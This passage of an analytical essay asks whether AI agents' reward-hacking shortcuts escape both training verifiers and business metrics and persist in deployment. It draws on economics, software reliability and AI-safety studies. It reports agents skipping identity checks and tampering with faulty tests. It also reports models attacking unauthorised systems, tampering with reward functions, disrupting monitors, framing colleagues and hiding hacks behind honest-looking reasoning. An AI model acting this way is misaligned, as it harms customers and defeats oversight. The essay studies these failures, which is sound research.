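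The measurement has weak points. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting by hand and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. This check could find false alarms but not violations that the judge missed. Some benchmark tasks also left out legitimate ways to help the customer, and the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the action never ran and the run passed by accident. The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, whether the agent ignored a question or paid out money against the rules.

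### Trivial and serious breaches

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) tests AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check the agent's trajectory against them, on 424 trajectories from τ²-bench. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedure. The results depend greatly on the severity of the violations.

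In one of these perfect runs, a customer suspected that she had booked overlapping flights. The agent found the conflicts, cancelled the two reservations she named and told her that refunds were on their way. AgentPex flagged the agent for writing to her and calling a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Only the missing check could plausibly hurt her, because a tool call can fail silently.

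The rule against combining text with a tool call accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for Claude. The paper appears to place these 449 in 128 of the 140 Claude runs. If so, at most 12 runs had no such violation, and at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs had one. The 83% violation rate among perfect runs would then be nearly as high if AgentPex had checked only this rule, so it is a very poor measure of danger.

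The serious breaches were much rarer and did not follow the overall scores. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required authentication 7 times in 140 runs, changing customers' accounts without verifying who they were, while Claude and GPT-4.1 never did so. Yet o4-mini scored highest for following the prescribed workflow, with 80.6 against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude, so a buyer who used a general compliance score instead of resolution rate would have picked the only agent that skipped identity checks.

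### Sixteen newer systems

By October 2026 developers had replaced the models in both studies with stronger ones. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 simulated business tasks. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations. Each task has its own checklist, which may cover the tools the agent must use, the inputs it gives them, the order in which it uses them, the content of its replies, the final data, and things it must not do. A run succeeds only if it passes every item. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%.

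For four of the systems, the researchers also had a language model judge success from the replies alone, without access to the tool calls or the database. The resulting success rates were 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points too high. Zendesk's verification also works from the text of the conversation, so the result suggests how such a check could err, though the gap might be larger or smaller at a company with other tasks and customers. In one run the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its replies, its tool calls and their order all passed, and the error showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

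Most of the gap came from the check on required tool calls, which removed 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks. In some of those, the agent will not have done the job at all, and in some it will have skipped a required step but still reached a correct result. In others, it may have taken a valid route that the checklist's author did not foresee, a problem Anthropic warns about.

The results on prohibitions are more encouraging than those of Cao and colleagues. The sixteen systems made 2,640 attempts at the 165 tasks that forbid something. They respected every prohibition in 2,408 attempts (91.2%) and passed the whole checklist in 1,764 (66.8%). Even if all 232 attempts that broke a prohibition had otherwise succeeded, they would make up about 12% of the apparent successes. This upper bound does not cover skipped required steps. The 91.2% may overstate how well the agents follow prohibitions, since an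 agent that gives up early also avoids doing anything forbidden.

### Operators who read trajectories

The second premise is about metrics, but a company that stores its agent's trajectories can also read them. Anthropic advises teams to sample trajectories every week and combine this with monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, since it holds that no single method catches everything. An operator who checked every refund conversation for a call to the identity tool would be a clear exception to the premise.

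However, "monitoring" often means tracking metrics and errors in live systems, which is how Anthropic uses "production monitoring". Anthropic lists the lack of a correct answer to grade against as one drawback of this method. It treats human reading of trajectories as a separate method, which takes a lot of time, does not scale and covers cases unevenly. A company can therefore truthfully say it monitors its agent even if nobody has looked at how the agent handles refunds. Anthropic's guide recommends sampling but does not give the share of live conversations that anyone reads, at Anthropic or elsewhere, and that share determines how often the exception applies.

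Programs could check far more trajectories than people do. AgentPex costs about $0.019 per trajectory, roughly 2% of what Fin charges for a resolution and 4% of what HubSpot charges. Handling the output is harder. The 723 violations in 140 Claude runs average about five per run. At that rate, a support desk with 1,000 conversations a day could expect some 5,000 flags, most of them about text sent along with a tool call. Sharma and colleagues expect developers to stop paying attention to the flags, and propose ranking violations by severity and merging repeats before anyone sees them.

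In one of Flynt's case studies, two leading language models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher because it was plausible. The record of tool calls showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on, and Flynt's rule-based check gave it 0. The study is by a single researcher and concerns an answer to a question, not a refund. Still, it suggests that a monitor needs a specific rule to compare with the tool calls, not just an impression of whether the conversation went well.

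Findings about an agent's method can affect which agent a company releases or buys. A retailer choosing between Kimi and Mistral would reverse its choice after applying the gate, and Sharma and colleagues advise against o4-mini where authentication is critical. It is less clear whether companies act on such findings. According to an OpenAI customer story, Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours, weighing latency, cost and quality. After release, Zendesk tracks resolution rate, edit rate and latency. The quality tests may include procedures, but resolution rate and latency do not depend on whether the agent followed them, and edit rate would help only if staff corrected the agent's procedure as well as its wording.

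Even teams that test intermediate steps may not let one failure stop a release. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change over a single failed run, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, and prefer to track pass rates over large batches. That is sensible for a habit such as forgetting to run the tests. For an identity check, the shop would also have to decide how many skipped checks per batch it will accept.

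## Why two checks that see the same thing catch little more than one

The shop's metric can still catch a shortcut that passed the verifier in training. How much this second check helps depends on whether the metric misses the same shortcuts as the verifier, which is the subject of the third premise.

Suppose the verifier misses 20% of all kinds of shortcut, and so does the metric. If their misses are independent, the metric catches four in five of the kinds that got past the verifier, and only 4% get past both. If they miss the same kinds, the metric catches none of the kinds that got past the verifier, and 20% get past both. Let $\kappa$ stand for the overlap, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. Then

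$$\text{share that passes both checks} = 0.04 + 0.16\,\kappa.$$

An overlap of 0.5, for example, lets 12% through.

A check that misses more shortcuts can therefore add more protection than one that misses fewer. The shop's metric misses only 20% of shortcuts, but the verifier misses the same ones, so 20% get past both. If the shop replaced the metric with a spot check that missed half of all shortcuts, independently of the verifier, 10% would get past both.

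### Training changes which shortcuts are left

The 20% figures cover all the shortcuts an agent might take, but users only encounter the ones that survive training. Suppose the refund agent starts with two bad habits, each in 1% of its attempts: marking a refund as "processed" without paying it, and paying a refund without verifying the customer's identity. The verifier looks at the payment records, so it rejects every fake refund, but it passes 90% of the attempts that skip the identity check.

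In the earlier model of training rounds, the fake refunds disappear after one round, while the agent skips checks in half of all attempts after about 11 rounds. If the shop's metric also detects missing money but not skipped checks, it would catch half of the untrained agent's shortcuts but none of the trained agent's. A shop that tested its metric on the untrained agent, or on a list of imagined bad behaviours, would greatly overestimate how well it works on the trained agent.

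Selection during training lowers the share of shortcuts a metric catches only if the metric and the verifier tend to miss the same kinds. A metric whose misses were independent of the verifier's would still catch 80% of the kinds of shortcut that survived training. But each kind it missed could appear in most of the agent's runs, because training had made it more common.

### When more data cannot help

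Let $O$ be whatever the metric depends on. For resolution rate, that is whether the conversation ended without a handoff or a request for more help. If

$$P(O \mid \text{shortcut}) = P(O \mid \text{honest work}),$$

then any number calculated from $O$ has the same distribution in both cases, whether the shop looks at ten tickets or ten million. An alarm based on such a number would go off exactly as often for an honest agent as for one that takes the shortcut.

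Training mostly spreads shortcuts that pass the verifier more often than honest work does, so few of the shortcuts that spread meet this condition exactly. A metric that resembles the verifier will show them as improvements.

The refund agent is a case of this. An A/B test on resolution rate compares 60% with 90%, and the random error in that comparison shrinks as the number of tickets grows:

| Tickets per version | Standard error of the difference | Expected gap of 30 points, in standard errors |
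|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8 points | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.7 points | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 16.5 |

After 20 tickets, a cautious team might still attribute the gap in resolved tickets to luck, but after 1,000 it would accept that the gap is real and release the agent that breaks the rule. The test is statistically sound, because that agent does resolve more tickets. To reach a different decision, the shop would have to measure something else.

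### When a second measure is worth having

Economists have studied a close relative of this problem, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when extra information about the worker's actions would improve a contract based on results alone. In his model the worker chooses an action $a$, which together with luck produces a result $x$, measured in money. The worker receives a share $s(x)$ and the employer keeps the rest. The best contract satisfies

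$$\frac{G'(x-s(x))}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}.$$

The left side is the value of one more dollar to the employer, divided by its value to the worker. The constant $\lambda$ reflects how well off the worker must be to take the job. If the right side were only $\lambda$, the contract would share the risk of bad luck as well as possible. The last term moves pay away from that ideal to encourage effort. In that term, $f(x,a)$ is the probability of the result $x$ given the action $a$, and $f_a$ is how much that probability changes when the worker tries a little harder. The ratio $f_a/f$ measures how strongly the result indicates effort, and $\mu$, which is positive, sets how much this affects pay.

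In Holmström's example, a repairman's level of care equals the average time a machine runs before it breaks. In one numerical case, if the employer could observe his care, the best arrangement would be fixed pay and a care level of 1. When the employer observes only the running time $x$, the best contract pays $(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{x}{2})^2$ and the repairman chooses a care level of ½, so the machine runs half as long on average. Paying for results still motivates some care here because running time depends on care. If an action doesn't change the probability of any result, $f_a$ is zero and the employer cannot base an incentive on the result.

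Holmström showed that any additional information about the action, "however imperfect", can make both sides better off. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give the exact condition. A second signal $y$ adds nothing if and only if $x$ is a sufficient statistic for the pair given $a$, which means that once the employer knows $x$, $y$ carries no further information about the action. In symbols, the joint probability splits into one factor without $a$ and one without $y$:

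$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a).$$

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb write that economists believe this principle to be the most robust result in this literature. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that it can fail when a common mathematical simplification is invalid. The simplification replaces the worker's full choice of effort with the condition that no small change in effort would make the worker better off. But the failures require a coincidence in the numbers, and almost any signal that is informative in a suitably broad sense still has value.

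Let $x$ be whether the refund went through and the ticket closed, and let $y$ be the shop's own count of closed tickets. Once $x$ is known, $y$ adds no information about whether the agent checked the customer's identity, even if the two sometimes differ because of recording errors. A log entry from the identity tool depends directly on whether the agent ran the check, so it would be useful even if the tool failed to log one check in five.

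Only the statistical part of this result applies to AI agents. Holmström's worker knows the contract and weighs pay against effort, whereas reinforcement learning just makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The result also does not show how much a signal is worth, so a very noisy record of the method could take more resources to collect than it saved.

### Attention moves to the measured task

A refund agent has several duties, and the shop measures some of them better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models workers in the same position. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from narrow models of pay for performance to this broader view.

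The worker divides effort $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ among the tasks at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer receives signals $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pays a wage $\alpha^{\mathsf T}x + \beta$, in which $\beta$ is fixed pay and each $\alpha$ is the rate for one signal. To the worker, the job is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of

$$\alpha^{\mathsf T}\mu(t) + \beta - C(t) - \tfrac12\, r\,\alpha^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\alpha.$$

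This is expected pay minus the cost of effort and a deduction for risk. The deduction grows with the worker's dislike of risk $r$ and with the errors in the signals, whose variances and covariances make up $\Sigma$.

Take two tasks, getting refunds through ($t_1$) and verifying identities ($t_2$), and two signals that both depend only on $t_1$:

$$x_1 = t_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = t_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

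Expected pay is then $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,t_1 + \beta$. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a unit of effort costs the same on either task but raises pay only when spent on refunds, so the worker spends none on identity checks. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the average of the signals has half the variance of either one, which gives the employer a better estimate of $t_1$ but leaves $t_2$ at zero.

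Holmström and Milgrom illustrate the pull towards the measured task with a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist, and that incentives for one task should get weaker as competing tasks become harder to measure. Employers can also restrict what the worker may do, which Holmström and Milgrom regard as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. A refund tool that pays only after an identity check is completed is one such restriction.

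A language model does not get tired of checking identities, so $C(t)$ has no literal counterpart. In the refund example, customers who give up during identity checks play the same role, because they reduce the agent's successes.

### Programs that failed together

In principle, two checks could still differ by chance if different people built them. Software engineers had hoped for this kind of difference from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs overrides any one team's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

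Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in close cases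 with limited precision.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. They suggest this may be partly because compilers and tests catch the slips that one person makes but miss the misconceptions that many people share. They did not test this explanation, but training filters an agent's shortcuts in a similar way.

The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, and Knight and Leveson responded to its critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, nobody can establish independence by experiment or safely assume it.

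*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake by using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

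Voting still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. But the 5,452 groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, very close to the worst group's 419. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program in a group made and left the ones that two members shared.

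Checks on an agent are less independent than the students' programs, because the students at least tried to cover the whole specification. A verifier and a business metric can both be based on the idea that a refund is finished when the money has moved and the ticket has closed, so that neither tests whether the agent checked the customer's identity.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models now often serve as verifiers in training and also check finished conversations, as Zendesk does for billing. A developer might use models from different companies, hoping their checks will be independent.

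*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

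Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models without an answer key. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of overlap that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

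Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were independent with the same accuracies. For two checks that each give only a right or wrong verdict and each miss 20%, this is the same $\kappa$ as in the arithmetic at the start, so both checks miss 4% when $\kappa$ is 0 and 20% when it is 1.

In a study by Goel and colleagues, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was 41% accurate and Llama-3.1-70B was 51% accurate.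 Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

These models are old by October 2026 standards, but newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

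Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit in programming. Voting among three or five programs gave about 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote them all. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed size, than on ordinary ones. These rare cases are where a backup would be most useful.

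None of these studies measured the overlap between a training verifier and a business metric. They show that using a different supplier does not by itself make a check independent. But in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, using different models helped much more than using different prompts or programming languages.

### Does use reveal more than training?

The strongest objection to the third premise is that a live service provides far more information than a training environment. Bugs surface, customers come back, and auditors look at records. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, claims that real users are harder to fool than a simulated check.

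Bugs missed in testing can surface later. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 48 programs that had passed 200 tests failed at least once in a million test cases. One fault in Knight and Leveson's programs caused 607 failures in a million, so it had about an 89% chance of getting through 200 random tests. But Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of their test cases represented about twenty years of operation. Both experiments also caught every wrong output by comparing the programs with a reference program. A shop has no such program, so a failure goes unrecorded unless someone notices it.

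Customers notice many failures, but sometimes only after the metric has counted the ticket as resolved. A card refund often takes longer to arrive than the 72 hours that HubSpot and Zendesk wait before counting a resolution. If the refund agent only pretended to pay, the customer might write again a week later. The shop would then have the evidence, but in a new ticket, which the agent could falsely resolve too.

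Rare harm is hard to detect even with the right metric. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and the shop runs its A/B test with 1,000 tickets per version. The difference in resolution rate is 16.5 standard errors, so the test is conclusive about that metric. But each version gets only one impostor's request on average, and there is a 37% chance that the version that skips the check gets none. Even if the shop included fraud losses in the test, it could learn almost nothing about them before choosing a version.

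Audits are the strongest part of the objection because an auditor who reads trajectories sees information that the metric doesn't capture. A shortcut also becomes easier for the auditor to find as it spreads in training. When the refund agent skips the check in 57% of attempts, as it does after 12 rounds in the earlier table, five trajectories picked at random have only a 1.5% chance of all including the check. If the agent still skipped it in only 1% of attempts, the auditor would need to read about 300 trajectories for a 95% chance of finding one case. An auditor who knows the rule can therefore find a common shortcut by reading a few conversations, even when the metric doesn't detect it.

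An audit of results alone does not have this advantage. An auditor who only confirmed that each refund matched an order and went to the right account would again miss skipped checks on honest customers.

How much use reveals therefore depends on the shortcut, and mainly on when the user would notice it:

| When the user notices | Example | What the company receives | Does resolution rate or task completion reflect it? |
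|---|---|---|---|
| At once | A coding agent delivers a program that does not start | A complaint, a repeated request or a demand for a human | Usually |
| Later | A refund marked "processed" never arrives, or a program fails on an unusual input | A new ticket or a bug report, days or months afterwards | Only if the counting period is still open and someone connects the two events |
| Never, but another person is harmed | An impostor collects a refund | A fraud complaint from the real customer | No, the ticket counts as a success |
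| Never, and nobody has been harmed yet | The agent pays the right customer without an identity check, or copies a correct answer from stored grading data | Nothing | No |

Shortcuts that users would notice at once are the least likely to reach them, because even a weak verifier rejects a program that does not start. When one does get through, the metric is a real second check.

Most false passes that survive training belong in the "later" row. There the two blind spots overlap only partly, and the shop can reduce the overlap by counting over a longer period and linking repeat tickets to the original ones. The objection is right about these cases, and the third premise is too strong if it means that a metric in use adds nothing.

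The two checks miss nearly all the same cases when an agent gets the right result by a forbidden method, as in some of Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes. If an agent skips an identity check and this harms someone else, that person's complaint will count against the agent only if someone traces the loss back to the conversation where the agent skipped the check.

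## Whether shortcuts learned in training reappear in use

When the checks in training and the metrics in use both miss a shortcut, it does harm only if the agent keeps taking it after release. The fourth premise is that the agent will, even though it then meets different customers, tools and instructions than in training, and usually no algorithm rewards it for closing a ticket.

A shortcut carries over if the agent takes it in use more often than it would have without the training that rewarded it. Seeing the shortcut in use is not enough to show this. Zhang's coding models wrote incorrect programs that passed weak tests before any reinforcement learning, and a refund agent might skip an identity check by mistake. To show carry-over, researchers compare the trained model with an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from before or during training) or with a copy trained on the same tasks with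 the loopholes closed.

Carry-over can take three forms:

- **The same trick on similar tasks.** The agent learned to skip identity checks in a simulated shop and now skips them in a real one.
- **A general readiness to cheat when graded.** Someone gives the refund agent a programming job, and it tampers with the tests because it has learned to go after whatever decides its score.
- **Misconduct with no grader in sight.** The agent lies to a colleague or disables a safety system although no score depends on it.

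The argument about metrics requires only that agents use the same shortcuts on tasks similar to those in training. If training also made them willing to cheat when graded, the argument would extend to shortcuts that were never rewarded. Researchers have closely studied whether agents misbehave even without a grader, because that would be a much bigger problem than skipped checks, but the argument does not depend on it.

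### Tricks that carry over to similar tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the models they had trained to hack, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on tasks kept out of training. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often. In one task, a model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more on this task as its training on other tasks went on. It also found a cheat the researchers had not expected, which was to do long calculations in advance and reuse the results while the timer ran.

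The shortcuts carried over inconsistently, though. The models often tried the first exploit they generated and then stopped. In a maze task where a model could have found the file that computed its reward, it seldom looked, but it exploited the file when it did. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks and a mild drive to use them, not a general disposition to cheat.

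The model family matters too. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, where a model learns by imitating examples, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to hack from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that finished models from the large companies all exploited flaws in how tasks were specified, in coding and elsewhere. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest, so the rest of a developer's training evidently has a large effect.

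A workplace agent's training may closely resemble its use, because developers build simulated workplaces so that skills will transfer. Bad habits can transfer too. A refund agent that learned to pay without asking for a code would meet the same kind of request, the same refund tool and the same impatient customers in the real shop. This is an inference that has not been measured for customer service, since Yudelson and Ivanov worked almost entirely with programming tasks.

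### Habit, or an eye on the grader

A model can keep using a trick out of habit, without any notion of being scored. For example, it may mark every difficult test as "skipped" because that worked before. Or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI call reward-seeking. In use, a habit should reappear whenever the task looks familiar, while a reward-seeker should cheat when it believes that cheating will score well.

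The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour, and so are a reward-seeker and an honest model, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written like news articles or research papers. One set of documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style, $f$, and a developer that prefers the opposite style, $\neg f$. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers computed

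$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ the developer's, and $\text{rate}_f$ how often the model used style $f$. A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, a model that sides with the developer has a negative one, and a model that cares about neither has a gap near zero. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models may recognise that as a test.

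Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers.

The next test concerns something more serious than coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

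| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time in one condition, and a tester who saw only that condition would have called it honest. These checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so customers never used them, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds a check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one coding style, the GPT-OSS 120b hacker's grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The Kimi K2.5 hacker's gap moved far less, which fits Redwood's view that Kimi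 had learned hacking less deeply.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on a released model as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking refund agent might therefore verify customers' identities if it believed something checked for this, but skip the step if it believed only closed tickets counted.

### An Opus model trained on hackable tasks

In 2026 Anthropic tested how heavy reward hacking affects a large model. Its researchers trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments (tasks used in real training runs) that they knew were hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what a normal run might produce if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting hacks.

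Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks, and it also misbehaved in other settings where doing so could improve its score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked systems it had no permission to touch to get the answers. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give dangerous weapons advice when a grader seemed to favour it, and get around safety monitoring to cheat. The checkpoint the researchers started from never made an unauthorised attack. The extra training on hackable tasks is the difference between the two models, so it very probably caused the change.

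Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no way to score higher by misbehaving. The researchers found no attempts at self-preservation, no sabotage of research and no interest in reward beyond the task at hand. They also found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong with the model. If a company vets an agent before buying it, a conversation with no score at stake would therefore give little warning of what the agent does when there is one.

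It is less clear that reward hacking explains what released models have done. The Hacker-Opus researchers tentatively call it a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents. Anthropic separately investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. It was most worried by reasoning in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and it found no definitive root cause for this. Such reasoning appeared in some transcripts from Anthropic's normal training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. This is compatible with the Hacker-Opus finding that enough reward hacking can produce behaviour like that in the incidents.

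Anthropic considers such misconduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the incidents did resemble a graded task in that each model had to retrieve a specific piece of secret information to succeed. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company found the incidents by searching transcripts, about 141,000 in the first scan and roughly 481 million in a later one.

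### Misconduct without a grader

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in its coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had first learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents.

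With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to hack, at least in most runs. With the documents, only the two Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent, as the results for the Olmo models trained on documents show:

| Run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
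| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall score appears to be a plain average of six tests. The four columns account for all of it, so the other two tests must have scored near zero. In the first run, framing a colleague makes up 65 of the 77 points.

Not all of this misalignment comes from hacking. Golechha and colleagues also trained copies of the models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its closed-loophole copy, but the 7B copy had also drifted towards misalignment, so the rise in the most extreme run is less certain than it looks. For two of the four models, the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined the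 documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120b was significantly less misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less in models that received no documents about hacking and discovered the tricks for themselves. On the same six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples instead. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

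These studies give only weak support for the idea that an agent that cheats on tests will also misbehave when nobody scores it. The evidence that it will cheat on other scored tasks is better. Golechha and colleagues also found that when they penalised a model for drifting away from its starting point, as the Tulu recipe does, it tended to learn the hack but write reasoning that described an honest solution. An operator who read only the reasoning would have missed the hack.

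### When the workplace names its test

If an agent's readiness to cheat depends on a grader, much ordinary use should not trigger it, because a person who wants help with a letter, for example, rarely states a scoring rule. Software work is different, because a team that tells its agent which tests decide whether its code is accepted has given the agent a grader. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that coding agents produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight is reduced to the automated test suite.

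*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work.

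Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which promised that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after he removed it.

Cheating spread further once agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, but the effect depended on the model:

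| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Vaid did not train any of these models, so his experiments cannot show that training made them ready to cheat. He favours the explanation that agents read "accepted" as permission that weakens the written rule, a mistake an agent could make without any interest in reward. A second explanation is that a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass, but that cannot account for the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Under either explanation, the practical result for a company is much the same. A sentence about what counts as finished work can outweigh a rule about how to do it. A shop that told its refund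 agent "a ticket counts as resolved once the refund is processed" would be taking a similar risk, although these experiments did not involve refunds.

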